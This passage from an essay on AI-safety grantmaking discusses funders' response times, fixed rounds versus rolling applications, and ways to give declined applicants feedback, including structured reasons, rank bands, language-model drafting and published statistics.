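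In September 2023, LTFF still took about two months on average to respond, which Zhang called obviously very bad. A participant in the discussion who had long raised money for nonprofits disagreed, guessing that a two-month reply is faster than at least 80% of foundations, a one-month reply is faster than 95%, and the average is three to six months. Academic grants mostly take even longer. Parikh had heard complaints about delays at three other funders, Open Philanthropy, SFF and Longview, and thought LTFF compared well given its mostly part-time staff.

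SFF's timing supports this defence. An applicant who asked SFF for up to $1.2 million waited about five months for a decision and received $90,000. The applicant remembered waits of two to three months in earlier years, and thought SFF was unusually slow that year because it was changing its process. SFF now tells people to expect six to eight months, so a five-month wait would be shorter than its current estimate.

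Critics answer that LTFF chose its own standard. Its website still gave four weeks as the typical wait and eight as the maximum when the average had already reached two months. Applicants can plan for a six-month wait if the foundation tells them to expect it. LTFF also funded many individuals, who are less able to wait than an established charity with several sources of income.

One commenter on the EAIF complaint suggested that people save a year's living costs before relying on grants, and ask for perhaps 30% to 40% more money to cover the gaps between grants. This is sensible advice for an individual, but funders would be paying for their own delays. If every applicant had asked for and received 30% more, LTFF's average grant in early 2023 would have risen from $35,000 to $45,500, and the same budget would have funded 23% fewer projects.

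Parikh and another fund manager agreed that LTFF should set more accurate expectations, but didn't think doing so would have raised the fund's impact by more than 10%. They meant this as a defence, and it fairly answers anyone who thinks better emails would have transformed the fund. But LTFF gave away about $10 million in 2022, so even a 1% improvement would have been worth about $100,000, far more than it costs to correct the dates on a website.

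### Fixed rounds or rolling applications

Hepburn's most ambitious proposal is to bring back fixed rounds and tie fundraising to them. The fund would accept applications and donations for 90 days, then close both. It would then know how much money it had and could rank the projects against one another without having to guess whether better ones would arrive later. It would announce a decision date that was, in his words, "embarrassingly achievable". At the end of the round, it would tell donors and applicants how much applicants had requested and how much it had been able to give. Applicants who learned that they were declined for lack of money might then help raise more.

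Rounds have other advantages for applicants. Hepburn thinks some people never get around to applying without a deadline, and he probably applied to SFF more often than to LTFF for this reason. Declined applicants also know when to try again. A refusal is easier to accept when the winners competed in the same round, because a weaker-looking project funded a year earlier may have faced a lower bar.

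A funding round would probably have given Hepburn's group a clear answer, because LTFF would have had to fund or decline the application on a known date instead of keeping it open while it looked for money. A refusal for lack of money might have been enough to reassure the donor.

An LTFF manager raised the main objection, replying that many of the fund's most valuable grants needed very quick decisions. Evaluation times also vary a great deal, so in a round, people with simple proposals wait longer than necessary, and the fund may have to reject a difficult proposal because it can't finish assessing it by the deadline. Bergal thought that accepting applications at any time had considerably increased LTFF's impact by bringing in projects that other funders would have missed.

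The extra wait can be large. If a fund accepts applications for 90 days and announces its decisions 30 days later, applicants wait between 30 and 120 days, depending on when they apply. The average is 75 days if applications are spread evenly, compared with a median of 29 at LTFF under rolling applications. Hepburn accepts this and thinks different funds should serve different needs. He blames much of the uncertainty at LTFF on its attempt to handle urgent, simple and complicated requests with one form, which left it unable to give a meaningful date for any of them.

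He points to Lightspeed Grants, a round that Lightcone ran with a clear decision date and small, fast grants for urgent cases. Habryka says that all applicants heard within two weeks whether they would get a fast grant, and that the main decisions came on time or perhaps a week or two late. The round distributed about $10 million. But it also took about eight months of staff time, and Habryka thought Lightcone would need around $500,000 a year to run such rounds again. Lightcone Commons, which combines rolling applications with quarterly rounds, has now made the decisions for its first round.

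### The Transformative AI Fund

When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, it kept rolling applications but tried to remove some of the other causes of delay. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis Foundation, runs the fund full-time, and Parikh advises it. At the launch, EA Funds was hiring an associate who would spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking, and was close to hiring someone to run operations across all its funds. It was also working with CEA on better procedures for legally complex grants.

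EA Funds argues that slow decisions make the field lose projects as well as goodwill, because people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a safer job. That is a good reason to be quick, though it is understandable that EA Funds is reluctant to promise a number of days after the trouble LTFF's three-week and eight-week figures caused. Astralis Foundation was more specific in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026, saying it expected to reply within four weeks and decide within eight.

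The new fund could still run short of money, even with a full-time team. It started with about $1 million and is still raising more. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. At LTFF's lifetime average of about $43,000 a grant, the initial money would pay for 23 projects, or about six weeks of grantmaking at LTFF's 2023 pace. EA Funds has not said what it will tell applicants if the fund has to put good projects on hold, as LTFF did in 2023.

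EA Funds asked people to judge the fund by its planned quarterly reports, but it has not yet listed any on the fund's page and still gives no response time there. When the first report comes out, the most useful figure for applicants will be the share of applications still undecided after 90 days, which a mean or median response time for completed decisions would leave out.

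## The view that short, structured feedback is affordable

Applicants who are told on time that they were declined may still have to guess why. Many people who want funders to give reasons accept that a grantmaker can't write hundreds of thoughtful letters, so they have proposed feedback that only requires ticking a box, giving a number or choosing a template. Most of these proposals reuse a judgement the evaluator has already made.

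### A reason from a menu

With a menu of standard reasons, the grantmaker picks one when closing the application, and the matching sentence goes into the rejection email. A reader of Linch's essay on grantmaking suggested three reasons: the approach might do harm, the application was too confusing to work out in the time available, or another funder was better placed to judge it. Someone else suggested two more, "other" and a hunch that the project would have little impact. Khorton drafted similar replies for the Future Fund. One said the project was outside the fund's scope. Another said it was in scope but the fund lacked confidence in one part, such as the founding team, and invited the applicant to reapply after changing that part.

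Even one sentence giving the reason for a rejection can keep an applicant from fixing the wrong thing. Someone whose project is out of scope should look for another funder, someone who wrote a confusing application should rewrite it, and someone whose project might do harm should talk to experts before starting it with their own savings.

Doubts about the applicant are harder to include in a list of standard reasons, and according to Linch's 2022 account, they were the usual reason for refusing a serious proposal. A British civil servant who has written about low-effort feedback suggests describing what the assessors did not see, for example that they got no clear idea of who would carry out the project. This is less painful to read than "you are not good enough", and sometimes more accurate. But it is misleading if the fund saw the applicant's record clearly and thought it was poor. A manager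 who expects an angry reply may also be tempted to tick the mildest reason instead of the true one.

TripleByte, a company that interviewed programmers, gave candidates short, structured feedback on a large scale. If an interviewer ticked a box for poor use of a debugger, the candidate's email included a ready-made paragraph on debuggers, with links. John Maxwell estimated that this added about 30 seconds per candidate. At that rate, a fund could give feedback on all 715 applications that LTFF left unfunded in 2023 in about six hours.

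An editor of TripleByte's emails described a slower process. The team sent perhaps 50 a day, which took up about a quarter of the editor's job. Editors removed swearing and unkind remarks, and sometimes wrote new text. Some interviewers left them only a sentence to work with. The method worked because every candidate took nearly the same interview, and the editor doubted that most effective altruist organisations could copy it. Grant proposals vary much more than programming interviews, so a fund's stock paragraphs would have to be vaguer.

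LTFF considered something similar. In the comments on *Grantmakers should give more feedback*, one of its fund managers described working with Manifund, a charitable funding platform, on a new dashboard for communicating with grantees. The manager hoped to extend it within the year to give brief, general feedback, but called this a prediction and not a commitment. Hiring, fundraising and faster evaluations were higher priorities.

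### The same list for everyone

Another of Linch's readers suggested sending every declined applicant a list of the ten most common reasons for rejection, with a note on why the fund doesn't give individual ones. Applicants would work out which reasons applied to them, preferably with the help of someone who had read the proposal. The fund would have to write the list only once, and nobody could take it as a personal attack.

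*Giving scalable feedback to job applicants (BC #16)* (gergo, 2026) reproduces one such letter, sent to people who had applied to be director of ENAIS, a European AI safety network. It described to candidates rejected at the first stage what the strongest applicants tended to have, such as a record of building the AI safety field and a willingness to live in Europe. It also gave reasons for rejecting others, such as having an impressive career but no experience in the field, or wanting to work on AI ethics when the job was about catastrophic risks. It warned that these were general patterns and that no candidate should assume all of them applied. Several recipients told gergo that they appreciated the letter.

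It helped that everyone had applied for the same job. A candidate who lived in Brazil and did not want to move could quickly find the problem. A fund that receives proposals for a podcast, a mathematics project and a summer school would need broader reasons, such as "the plan did not seem likely to achieve enough for its cost", and almost any declined applicant could believe that these applied to them. People will also tend to choose the least painful explanation, so an applicant with poor judgement may read all ten reasons and decide that the problem was a vague budget.

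The list would still help correct common misunderstandings, and it takes almost no work per applicant. A fund could improve it by combining it with the menu, so that everyone receives all ten reasons with the one or two that mattered most in their case marked.

### Where the application stood

One commenter recalled a message from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) that told them they were not in the top N% of rejections but gave no reason. The commenter was quoting from memory and didn't give the value of N. They thought the message had taken no extra work, because SFF already ranked applications, and they wanted other funders to do the same. The message also implied that SFF gave detailed feedback to rejected applicants in the top N%. SFF's current policy rules out such feedback for anyone it declines.

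A rank band is most useful for deciding whether to apply again. In this example, as before, an application takes 12 hours, the applicant's time is worth $50 an hour, and a grant is worth $5,000 more than the next-best option. A revised proposal succeeds 25% of the time if the first one was in the top fifth of rejections, and 4% of the time otherwise. These success rates are invented.

| What the applicant knows | Chance of success | Expected gain per hour | Worth reapplying? |
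|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the fund declined | 8.2% | $34 | No |
| In the top fifth of rejections | 25% | $104 | Yes |
| Not in the top fifth | 4% | $17 | No |

If a rejection doesn't include a band showing how close the application came to being funded, a sensible applicant gives up, and the fund never sees the revised proposals that were most likely to succeed. An optimistic applicant applies again, whatever their chances. A band helps both decide whether to reapply, but it doesn't tell them what to change.

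A fund that scores its applications, as ARM Fund does, could produce the bands automatically. But a band can look more precise than the judgement behind it. In the earlier example of a near miss, three managers gave scores of 3, 2 and 2. If one of the 2s had been a 3, the average would have risen from 2.33 to 2.67 and the project might have received funding. SFF's Recommenders also rank the same project very differently. Giving applicants a wide band, with a warning that other evaluators might disagree, would be more honest than giving them an exact position.

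Some people want more detail than a band. One commenter on the Romanian founder's essay proposed a star rating, with a public guide explaining what each rating meant and what to do next, such as talking to someone who had won a grant for similar work. The commenter accepted that one star would hurt, but thought it paternalistic to protect people from it. Another commenter pointed to Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, where up to five anonymous assessors score each bid against set questions. All applicants receive the scores and comments, and occasionally a note that the agency has removed an outlying score.

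That gives applicants a good idea of which part of a bid was weak. But the same commenter saw two difficulties in copying it. Effective altruism is a small community, so an applicant might guess who gave them one out of five for "team" and then meet that person at a party. Applicants also learn to write for explicit criteria, which makes a high score less informative.

Experience from hiring suggests that low scores are upsetting but bearable. Someone who tried sending scores to job applicants in effective altruism found that at least one was upset, and that adding caveats and answering questions took more time than it first seemed, though perhaps not many hours overall. A candidate elsewhere received their own scores along with everyone else's, with names removed, and saw that they had done much worse than expected. They felt bad for a day or two, but called it the best and most accurate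 feedback they had ever received.

### Detailed comments for near misses

A fund could turn Low's view of when feedback is most useful into a rule. Whenever a near miss had a clear remedy, the grantmaker would explain it to the applicant. An applicant might learn, for example, that the fund would probably support the same project if it had an experienced supervisor.

The rule avoids much of the risk of over-updating, since the fund gives advice only when it really wants the change. It also limits angry replies, because most declined applicants get no comments to argue with. Its main weakness is that it may apply to very few people. One commenter who had read grant proposals found that most were closer to "this idea doesn't make any sense" than to an idea missing just one thing, and suspected that applicants in the second group often got advice already. Another thought grantmakers kept quiet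 about obvious improvements because the proposal usually had several other problems, and mentioning one would give false hope.

If this is right, Low's rule mostly describes what conscientious grantmakers already do. A fund could still make the practice more reliable by requiring a manager to record, for each near miss, either a clear remedy or that there wasn't one. If there wasn't one, the fund could at least tell the applicant that the decision was close. The fund should also avoid making the remedy sound like a promise, because an applicant may do exactly what it asked and still be declined if the fund runs short of money and raises its bar.

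### Revise and resubmit

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical AI safety research included "revise and resubmit", a term borrowed from academic journals, as a possible reply to applicants. This reply gives the applicant a definite next step and shows that the funder thinks the project is worth reading again. Rewriting a 300-word expression of interest (EOI) is also far less work than rewriting a full proposal.

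This takes the funder's time. Coefficient Giving kept the form open for three extra months for these applicants and warned that replies would be slower than normal because most of its staff had moved on to other stages. It also accepted late submissions from other people during those months, though with a high bar. It has not published how many revised EOIs led to grants, so outsiders can't tell whether the second reading was worth the effort.

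A "revise and resubmit" reply also needs to explain what to revise. Otherwise, an applicant may change the best part of the proposal. In the discussion about the Future Fund, one participant worried that people who knew the categories would read too much into getting "reject" instead of "revise and resubmit". This could discourage somebody with a good idea for a quite different project. A funder could reduce that risk by stating that a rejection applies only to the project submitted.

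### Letters for different refusals

AI safety fellowships, which train people or place them with mentors, vary their rejection letters more than grant funders do. The 2026 essay on fellowship rejections draws on letters from about 20 organisations, and a later update added several more. The letters are a convenience sample and aren't representative, since they came from the writer's own rejections, from colleagues and from some of the organisations. The writer used the language model Claude to look for common features.

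Almost every letter told people to apply again, and nearly half recommended the training organisation BlueDot. The essay sorts declined applicants into four groups. The first, near misses, were good enough, but there was no room for them. The second needed more training. The third had applied to the wrong stream, such as a technical programme when they belonged in policy. The fourth, long shots, might not be a good fit even after more training.

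ML4Good, which runs AI safety training programmes, had seven versions of its rejection letter. It encouraged overqualified applicants to apply as teachers, put near misses on a waiting list and pointed others to a more suitable stream. The letters shared a structure, so most of the work was in setting them up. SPAR, a mentored research programme, had a separate letter for the top 10% of those it rejected. MATS, another research programme, wrote different letters for different stages. Applicants who reached its third round got long comments on their work test and resources chosen for their project, and a language model generated much of the text.

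A grant funder could borrow most of this sorting.

| Fellowship applicant | Nearest grant equivalent | What the funder could write |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A project just below the funding bar | This was close. May we show it to other funders? |
| Needs more training | A good idea from someone without the skills or record | Find an experienced partner, or ask for a small first stage. |
| Wrong stream | A project outside the fund's scope | This other fund or call may suit you better. |
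| Long shot | A project the fund would not support in any likely form | We don't recommend revising this for us. |

The advice carries over to grants less well than the categories. A fellowship can recommend a course because its applicants are mostly trying to acquire similar skills, but a course won't fix a project whose results wouldn't matter much. The fellowship categories also describe people, but a grant refusal concerns a particular person doing a particular project, so a funder should attach the category to the proposal. The same researcher could be a long shot with one proposal and a near miss with the next. MATS's practice of giving more detail at later stages carries over easily, because an applicant who has spent six hours on a full proposal and answered questions on a call has given the funder more to comment on than someone who sent 300 words.

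Separate letters for near misses and long shots help only if their content differs. The essay's writer later published two templates for a fellowship in Lisbon, written with Claude's help. The near-miss template tells applicants that they were among the strongest and what the organisers look for. The long-shot template tells applicants that the programme had to turn away people it would have been glad to work with and that the decision is not a judgement on their potential, and it invites them to apply again. This is kind, but a long shot could easily mistake it for the near-miss letter.

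### The cost in hours

The following table is an illustration based on LTFF's 715 unfunded applications in 2023. It uses Habryka's estimate that the fund made about 250 grants a year with one and a half full-time people, and assumes that a full-time year is 2,000 hours. On those figures, the fund spent about 12 hours of staff time per grant, including time spent on declined applications.

| Feedback | Hours a year | Share of staff time | Equivalent in grants |
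|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes for everyone | 60 | 2% | 5 |
| 2 hours for the top tenth only | 143 | 5% | 12 |
| 2 hours for the top tenth, 5 minutes for the rest | 197 | 7% | 16 |
| 30 minutes for everyone | 358 | 12% | 30 |

Five minutes is enough to choose a reason, check the rank band and add a few words, but probably not if colleagues have to approve the wording. The estimate also leaves out replies. If one recipient in ten wrote back and each exchange took 20 minutes, the first option would take about 84 hours instead of 60. However, some of the 715 applications were withdrawn or irrelevant, and these need hardly any time.

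A commenter on the Romanian founder's essay asked how much lower a chance of funding applicants would accept in return for brief or detailed feedback. If grants fell in proportion to the staff time lost, spending five minutes on feedback for every applicant would have lowered LTFF's 2023 success rate from 21.5% to 21.1%, and spending 30 minutes would have lowered it to 18.9%. Many applicants would presumably accept a drop to 21.1%, but it is much less clear that they would accept 18.9%. LTFF was short of money as well as time that year, so giving feedback might have slowed decisions rather than reduced the number of grants.

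The third option looks like the best use of a limited budget. Everyone learns something, and nearly three-quarters of the time goes to the people most likely to succeed with a better proposal. If only half of the top tenth met Low's requirement of a problem with a clear remedy, the detailed comments would take about 72 hours instead of 143.

### Making feedback easier to give

Applicants can also make feedback easier to give. Low is happier to give it when people explain why they want it and why they are asking Low in particular. A question about whether the budget was a serious problem takes less work to answer than a general request for thoughts. Low also likes questions about what to do next, such as whether a rejection should count strongly against doing this kind of work at all, but warns that other decision-makers may not.

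An applicant who writes back should make clear whether they are asking for an explanation, appealing the decision or just disagreeing. Even if they disagree with the feedback, they can learn from it, since it at least shows how the proposal came across to one reader. Low finds it discouraging when applicants dismiss comments or expect to be fully convinced, but has mixed feelings about this and also thinks that decision-makers in effective altruism should explain themselves.

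Applicants who can't get an answer from the funder often ask many other people. Low gets a little nervous about this because the best advisers understand both the field and the applicant, and few people do. When applicants have asked widely for comments, Low has seen people encourage a weak combination of person and project and discourage a strong one. Applicants may do better to start with a few well-informed people, improve the plan and then decide whom to ask next.

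A funder can make it easier to ask for feedback by adding a box to the application form for people who want it if they are declined. Maxwell suggested to his boss at TripleByte that feedback should be optional, to save time and avoid offending people who didn't want it. The company kept sending it to everyone, but Maxwell still recommends an opt-in for organisations starting from scratch. The funder could also ask applicants which part of the proposal they are least sure about, which would give the grantmaker somewhere to start.

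### Language models on both sides

Language models can now do much of what TripleByte's editors did by hand. One employer that gives feedback to promising candidates already uses ChatGPT to make its notes more tactful before sending them. (Most of those who reapply after detailed feedback still fall short, but the few who improve greatly usually become strong long-term employees.)

A small grant programme for medical educators at the University of California, San Francisco, has three people review each proposal and gives every team feedback. *Using Large Language Models for Educational Grant Review* (2026) describes software the programme has tried, which sorts the reviewers' comments into strengths, weaknesses, timeline and budget, then produces a summary for staff to check. The paper reports that the software agreed with human staff on 23 of 27 proposals in early checks of things like word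 counts, but the programme had not yet measured how much staff needed to correct the summaries. The paper gives no figure for time saved.

If a model drafted the letters, an AI safety fund would only have to check them. The model might soften a blunt remark in the internal notes but leave in a detail that identifies a confidential referee, so somebody who knows the case has to read the draft. If checking took ten minutes per letter, instead of the 30 needed to write one, LTFF would spend 119 hours a year on feedback for everyone rather than 358.

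Letting the model supply the reasons as well is riskier. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) compared six models' scores for 2,267 British grant applications with experts' scores, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The best model's correlation with individual reviewers averaged 0.19, compared with 0.24 among the reviewers themselves. Its correlation with individual members of the funding panels was 0.14, compared with 0.38 among the members. All six were small open models from the first half of 2025, so a current model might do much better. But even a model with excellent judgement would give its own reasons, and an applicant needs to know what the people who declined the proposal thought.

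Applicants also care who makes the decision. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (September 2026) described academics' dismay after CRANE, a cybersecurity research network, used AI to reject half the proposals in a call before any person had read them. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, funded the call. After the backlash, CRANE promised to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). UKRI itself is starting more cautiously, with a trial that compares AI assessments of past applications with people's decisions.

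The same AI tools make applications easier to write. *AI and the future of funding applications*, by the British charity research institute IVAR, warns that AI is already increasing the number of applications, including speculative ones, and that badly used AI does not improve their quality. It also says that applicants with few resources can benefit from AI's help with structure and translation.

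AI's share of the recent growth in applications is uncertain. Applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants rose by 60% in a year, from 4,807 to 7,710, and Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) puts the projected success rate at about 4.8%, down from 8.8%. But the council had also widened eligibility, from researchers two to seven years past their PhD to anyone up to ten years past it. Salmon's *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026) attributes high demand in the UK partly to AI and partly to tighter finances.

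If LTFF's 911 applications had risen by the same 60% while the number of grants stayed the same, the fund would have had about 1,260 declined applicants. Ten minutes of checking for each would take 210 hours, still well below the 358 hours for writing to 715 people by hand. But reading the extra 547 applications, at half an hour each, would take another 273 hours, which is more time than the feedback would take.

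Language models can make some kinds of feedback less useful. If a fund tells applicants their application was confusing, they can use a language model to produce a clearer version in a minute, and the fund may soon receive a well-written proposal for the same weak project. A request for a small pilot or an experienced supervisor is much harder to satisfy by rewriting the form.

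## The view that information should be public instead of individual

Some people would rather have funders publish information for all applicants than write to each one. Even the shortest individual feedback requires somebody to go back to each application. A fund could instead explain its grants, give examples of close decisions, release statistics, or let outsiders review applications publicly. Most of this work doesn't grow with the number of rejections, and people can use the results before they apply. But each reader has to work out which parts are relevant to them.

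### Unclear criteria

A reader asked why LTFF's December 2021 grant report came out late. The reader had dealt with dozens of people who were wary of applying because they couldn't tell whether it was worth the effort. Parikh found their wariness a little confusing. The form took less than an hour and applicants could request any amount, so the expected return per hour seemed very high at past acceptance rates.

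Another reader knew someone who had taken the form much more seriously. This person asked several people for comments, rewrote the application from scratch at least once, and probably spent more than 30 hours on it. The grant led to a big raise and a more exciting job, so the effort was probably worth it. But the application took at least 30 times as long as the fund intended, and an applicant who knew what the managers cared about could presumably have skipped some of the work.

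Applicants to Open Philanthropy also had to work out whose criteria mattered, because Open Philanthropy recommended grants and Good Ventures paid for most of them. In a discussion under *lukeprog's quick takes*, a commenter argued that it no longer made sense to talk about Open Philanthropy funding something. Organisations needed to know what Good Ventures was likely to pay for, and in which areas the recommendations it received still closely matched Open Philanthropy's own cost-effectiveness estimates. In other areas, an applicant could persuade Open Philanthropy's staff that a project was excellent and still get no money, and better criteria for judging projects would not have warned them of this.

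Information about how a funder finds grants is sometimes more useful to applicants than its criteria. Manifund, which publishes profiles of AI safety funders, reports that Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than through applications. A rejected applicant who reads this might do better to publish good work where the staff will see it than to spend another month on a proposal.

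### Published reasoning

LTFF's long 2019 reports came closest to showing applicants how a grantmaker thinks. The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote it up, in as much detail as they had time for. Habryka tried to give the arguments that had actually persuaded him, though he noted that others were often easier to defend publicly.

One of these grants paid for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction about scientific thinking, as prizes for young people at mathematics olympiads. This was an odd purchase for an AI safety funder, so the explanation is useful. Habryka considered how the book affects its readers, whether olympiad medalists are a good audience, and whether the team could carry out the plan. The team's ability to do so was the weakest point, since he did not know the main organiser and had seen no strong endorsement, but he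 was reassured that the team was coordinating with two groups that had already done similar things well. A declined applicant with an unusual project could have learned from this that applicants unknown to a funder can make up for a thin record by working with people who have a better one.

Another write-up explained a grant to a researcher who had recently left a job and was looking for a new role. Habryka had looked only briefly at her research and said that its quality was not why he recommended the grant. He would want to read much more of it if she asked for more money in six months to work alone, so she knew what a renewal would depend on before spending any of the money.

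The reports could also be uncomfortable reading for declined applicants. A different manager recommended three independent researchers partly because he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them, and one of the three had co-founded a software company with him. A declined applicant who had never met a fund manager could fairly conclude that not knowing one was a disadvantage, which they would not have learned from a standard rejection reason.

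The write-ups soon got shorter. The introduction to the Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* report attributed this to a larger number of grants and the managers' limited time. The fund still thought explaining its decisions was valuable, but it planned to describe most grants in one sentence and write longer explanations only for large or especially interesting ones. One sentence is usually long enough to describe a grant's purpose, but not to explain why the fund chose it or what nearly stopped it.

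The reader who had asked about the delay suggested hiring an assistant to do basic tasks, and offered to argue for donations to pay for it. Parikh doubted that this would speed up the reports much, because the managers themselves had to write the reasons for their grants. EA Funds was about to open a public database of its grants, but he was more excited about explaining grants than listing them, because explanations could improve people's taste in projects. He also made the common point that the time might do more good elsewhere.

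Parikh also thought LTFF had less need to be transparent, except to encourage good norms and guide future projects, because much of its money came from Open Philanthropy. A fund with one large, well-informed donor may well owe the public less explanation of its spending. But this reason is weaker from an applicant's point of view, because applicants need to know what the fund is looking for regardless of who finances it.

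Open Philanthropy's stated mission included sharing its findings so that others could build on them, and it used to publish an in-depth write-up of most grants. In September 2016, early in its work on AI safety, it announced that it would still write about some grants in detail, but no longer by default.

Before then, Open Philanthropy had occasionally left a grant unexplained, because clear write-ups took up scarce staff time and grantees were sometimes uncomfortable with what it wanted to say. It linked every unexplained grant to the same general page about its policy, because it didn't want a missing write-up to seem extremely unusual. This was considerate towards grantees, since readers will wonder what is wrong with the other five if a funder explains 95 grants out of 100.

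An EA Forum reader described a foundation that shared its grant write-ups with a few like-minded foundations but not with the public. It also sent them to the reader, who called them "a treasure trove of useful information", but it refused to let the reader post them. The foundation doubted that broad public feedback would be very useful, worried about its reputation, and had too few staff to answer critics. The reader thought it was a shame that the expectation of replying to criticism could stop a funder from publishing anything.

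A funder can reduce these burdens and still publish some write-ups. Ten good write-ups a year, at three hours each, take 30 hours however many people apply. The fund could choose grants that cover different kinds of projects and include only grantees who don't mind. The harder problem is that write-ups of grants cover only successful applications. A declined applicant can see that Habryka funded the olympiad team despite his doubts, but not how much more serious those doubts would have had to be for him to reject it.

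### Examples near the funding bar

In 2023 LTFF began publishing fictionalised examples of applications near its funding bar, changing the details so that nobody could recognise the applicants. The list it posted in November had ten projects that it had very narrowly refused for lack of money. Each was based on one to three real applications from the previous three months.

In one example, a machine learning engineer with a background in chess requested $25,000 to continue work on a chess-playing language model. The aim was to find ways to make such a model follow general principles of behaviour, such as playing less aggressively. An earlier LTFF grant had funded the past year's work, which produced a training dataset and some first results. In another example, an applicant requested $50,000 for nine months of research on detecting lies by language models. The applicant had two workshop papers,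 one of which had placed in the top three in a competition, and had already received a smaller LTFF grant. The fund judged the work from that grant fairly successful, but not among the top 5% of its grantees' work from the previous year.

An applicant could learn from that last detail that a previous grant that went fairly well did not guarantee another, at least when money was tight. Someone with one workshop paper and no earlier grant could also use the example to gauge the competition. Applicants who see only published grants may compare themselves with the most impressive winners, and a list of close decisions gives them a better comparison.

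The fund worried that the list might put off promising applicants because it consisted of good projects that had received no funding. A reader suggested that examples just above the funding bar would be less discouraging. A fund manager replied that those projects looked much the same, because quality did not drop sharply at the bar. A researcher who had narrowly missed a grant could infer from this that people with very similar proposals had received one.

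The next list, published in 2024, had nine projects that the Long-Term Future Fund had "narrowly rejected or accepted" in the previous six months. It did not show which had been accepted. One reader really wanted this information and wondered whether the fund had rejected all nine.

The omission mattered little to donors, the main audience. They wanted to know what sort of project their money would pay for, and the fund told them to expect projects roughly like these or slightly weaker. The omission mattered more to applicants. The cheapest example was a $6,000 stipend for someone with a full-time job in industry, who would spend weekends trying to replace small components used in interpreting language models with readable Python programs. Without knowing whether LTFF funded it, a reader planning something similar can't tell whether people with jobs can get small grants for weekend research,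 or whether a strong CV and a tiny budget were not enough.

The 2024 descriptions also read like summaries of the applicants' strengths. One, for example, describes a community-building project in Southeast Asia that had grown from 20 to more than 250 active members and satisfied 85% of the people at its workshops, but nothing in it suggests why the application was a close call. Because the examples were fictional, the fund could have added its verdict and main doubt in a dozen words without exposing anyone.

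The same reader asked whether a project just below the bar would pass if the applicant requested 10% to 25% less. LTFF had more or less answered this a year earlier, when somebody pointed out that cutting a salary by 20% makes a grant 25% more cost-effective. The fund said it made such counter-offers fairly regularly, but that applicants' other options often made a 20% cut unattractive. An attentive reader had still missed this public answer, which was in a comment under an older post. Funders that rely on public information need to collect it somewhere applicants will look, such as the application page.

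### Statistics on reasons

David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, accepts that funders can't really give individual feedback and asks them to share statistics instead. A funder would keep a chart with a score or a yes-or-no answer for each main reason an application did well or badly, then publish the totals. The table lists the proposal's examples and how an applicant might use each one. The percentages are invented.

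| Figure a funder might publish | What an applicant could do with it |
|---|---|
| 30% did not pursue the funder's AI safety objectives | Check the project's scope, and discount the headline acceptance rate if it fits |
| 20% would receive funding if the funder had more money | Try other donors, or apply again when the budget grows |
| 40% would get a closer look if the funder had more money | Treat a refusal as weak evidence about the project |
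| Some share were too hard to understand | Ask an outsider to read the proposal and explain it back |
| Some share had a flaw in the theory of change, the account of how the work leads to its goal | Write out each step and look for the least convincing one |

Kristoffersson thinks figures on what applicants did well would be just as interesting, and some of the numbers would also help donors. A fund might be able to start by releasing a few figures from records it already keeps.

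To see how useful such figures could be, suppose a fund receives 1,000 applications. It funds 100, and the other 900 divide as in the first three rows of the table. Someone who sees only the acceptance rate would estimate a 10% chance. But 300 applications were out of scope, so an applicant whose project clearly fit had a chance of about 14%. Of the 600 that fit and were declined, the fund would have supported 200 with a larger budget and had not looked closely at the other 400. A declined applicant in this group therefore knows there is a one-in-three chance that the only obstacle was the fund's budget. In this example, the fund did not judge any project too weak after careful review, so giving up after one refusal would be a mistake.

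Real figures would be less encouraging, and they would still describe the group rather than the individual. Most people whose proposals were impossible to follow will assume they belong to the 200. To address this, Kristoffersson suggests that applicants could email from the address on their application and automatically receive whichever of their own scores the funder was willing to release. The proposal would then no longer be purely public information, and it would have the same strengths and weaknesses as rank bands.

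The European AI Fund, which supports civil society organisations, reported in *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call* that it had received 159 applications and could award grants to seven organisations from a budget of €200,000. It said that with more money it could have funded at least three times as many. That means at least 14 of the 152 declined applicants, or about one in eleven, had a project the fund would have supported. Publishing this estimate took almost no effort, and it gives declined applicants a rough idea of how likely it is that they were declined only for lack of money.

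A funder can also publish reasons without numbers. The blog Astral Codex Ten's grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications, and its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) addressed the rejected applicants together. It said that many had great ideas that the programme turned down because it couldn't study them closely enough, had a complicated conflict of interest or lacked the money, and that others had good ideas that didn't suit the programme's approach to giving. It also said that a few were suffering from "LLM psychosis", meaning delusions linked to their chatbot use, and should get help.

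This is kinder and more honest than a form letter, but it shows why Kristoffersson wants percentages. "Many" could mean 100 people or 500, and a reader's best guess about their own case depends on which it is. The case for private feedback is strongest with the last category, because someone with delusions is unlikely to recognise the description, while an anxious applicant with a sound but unusual idea might worry that it was about them.

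The main risk of publishing criteria is that applicants will tailor their applications to them. Kristoffersson agrees this would happen but argues it would mostly be good, provided the criteria are good proxies for value. Applicants would then describe good projects more clearly, so the fund would reject fewer of them by mistake. They would also improve the projects themselves, for example by fixing a gap in the theory of change.

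The organisers of Lightcone Commons think that very few reliable signs distinguish good grants from bad ones, and that even fewer are hard to fake. Applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial. But the organisers also complain that applicants have to approach dozens of funders and keep reframing their application so that each one will understand it. So applicants already tailor what they write, and the ones who know the funders do it best. Publishing the criteria would at least spread that advantage more evenly.

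Whether publishing a funding criterion makes proposals less informative probably depends on how easily applicants can fake meeting it. A small pilot is much harder to fake than a clearly written plan.

### Open review

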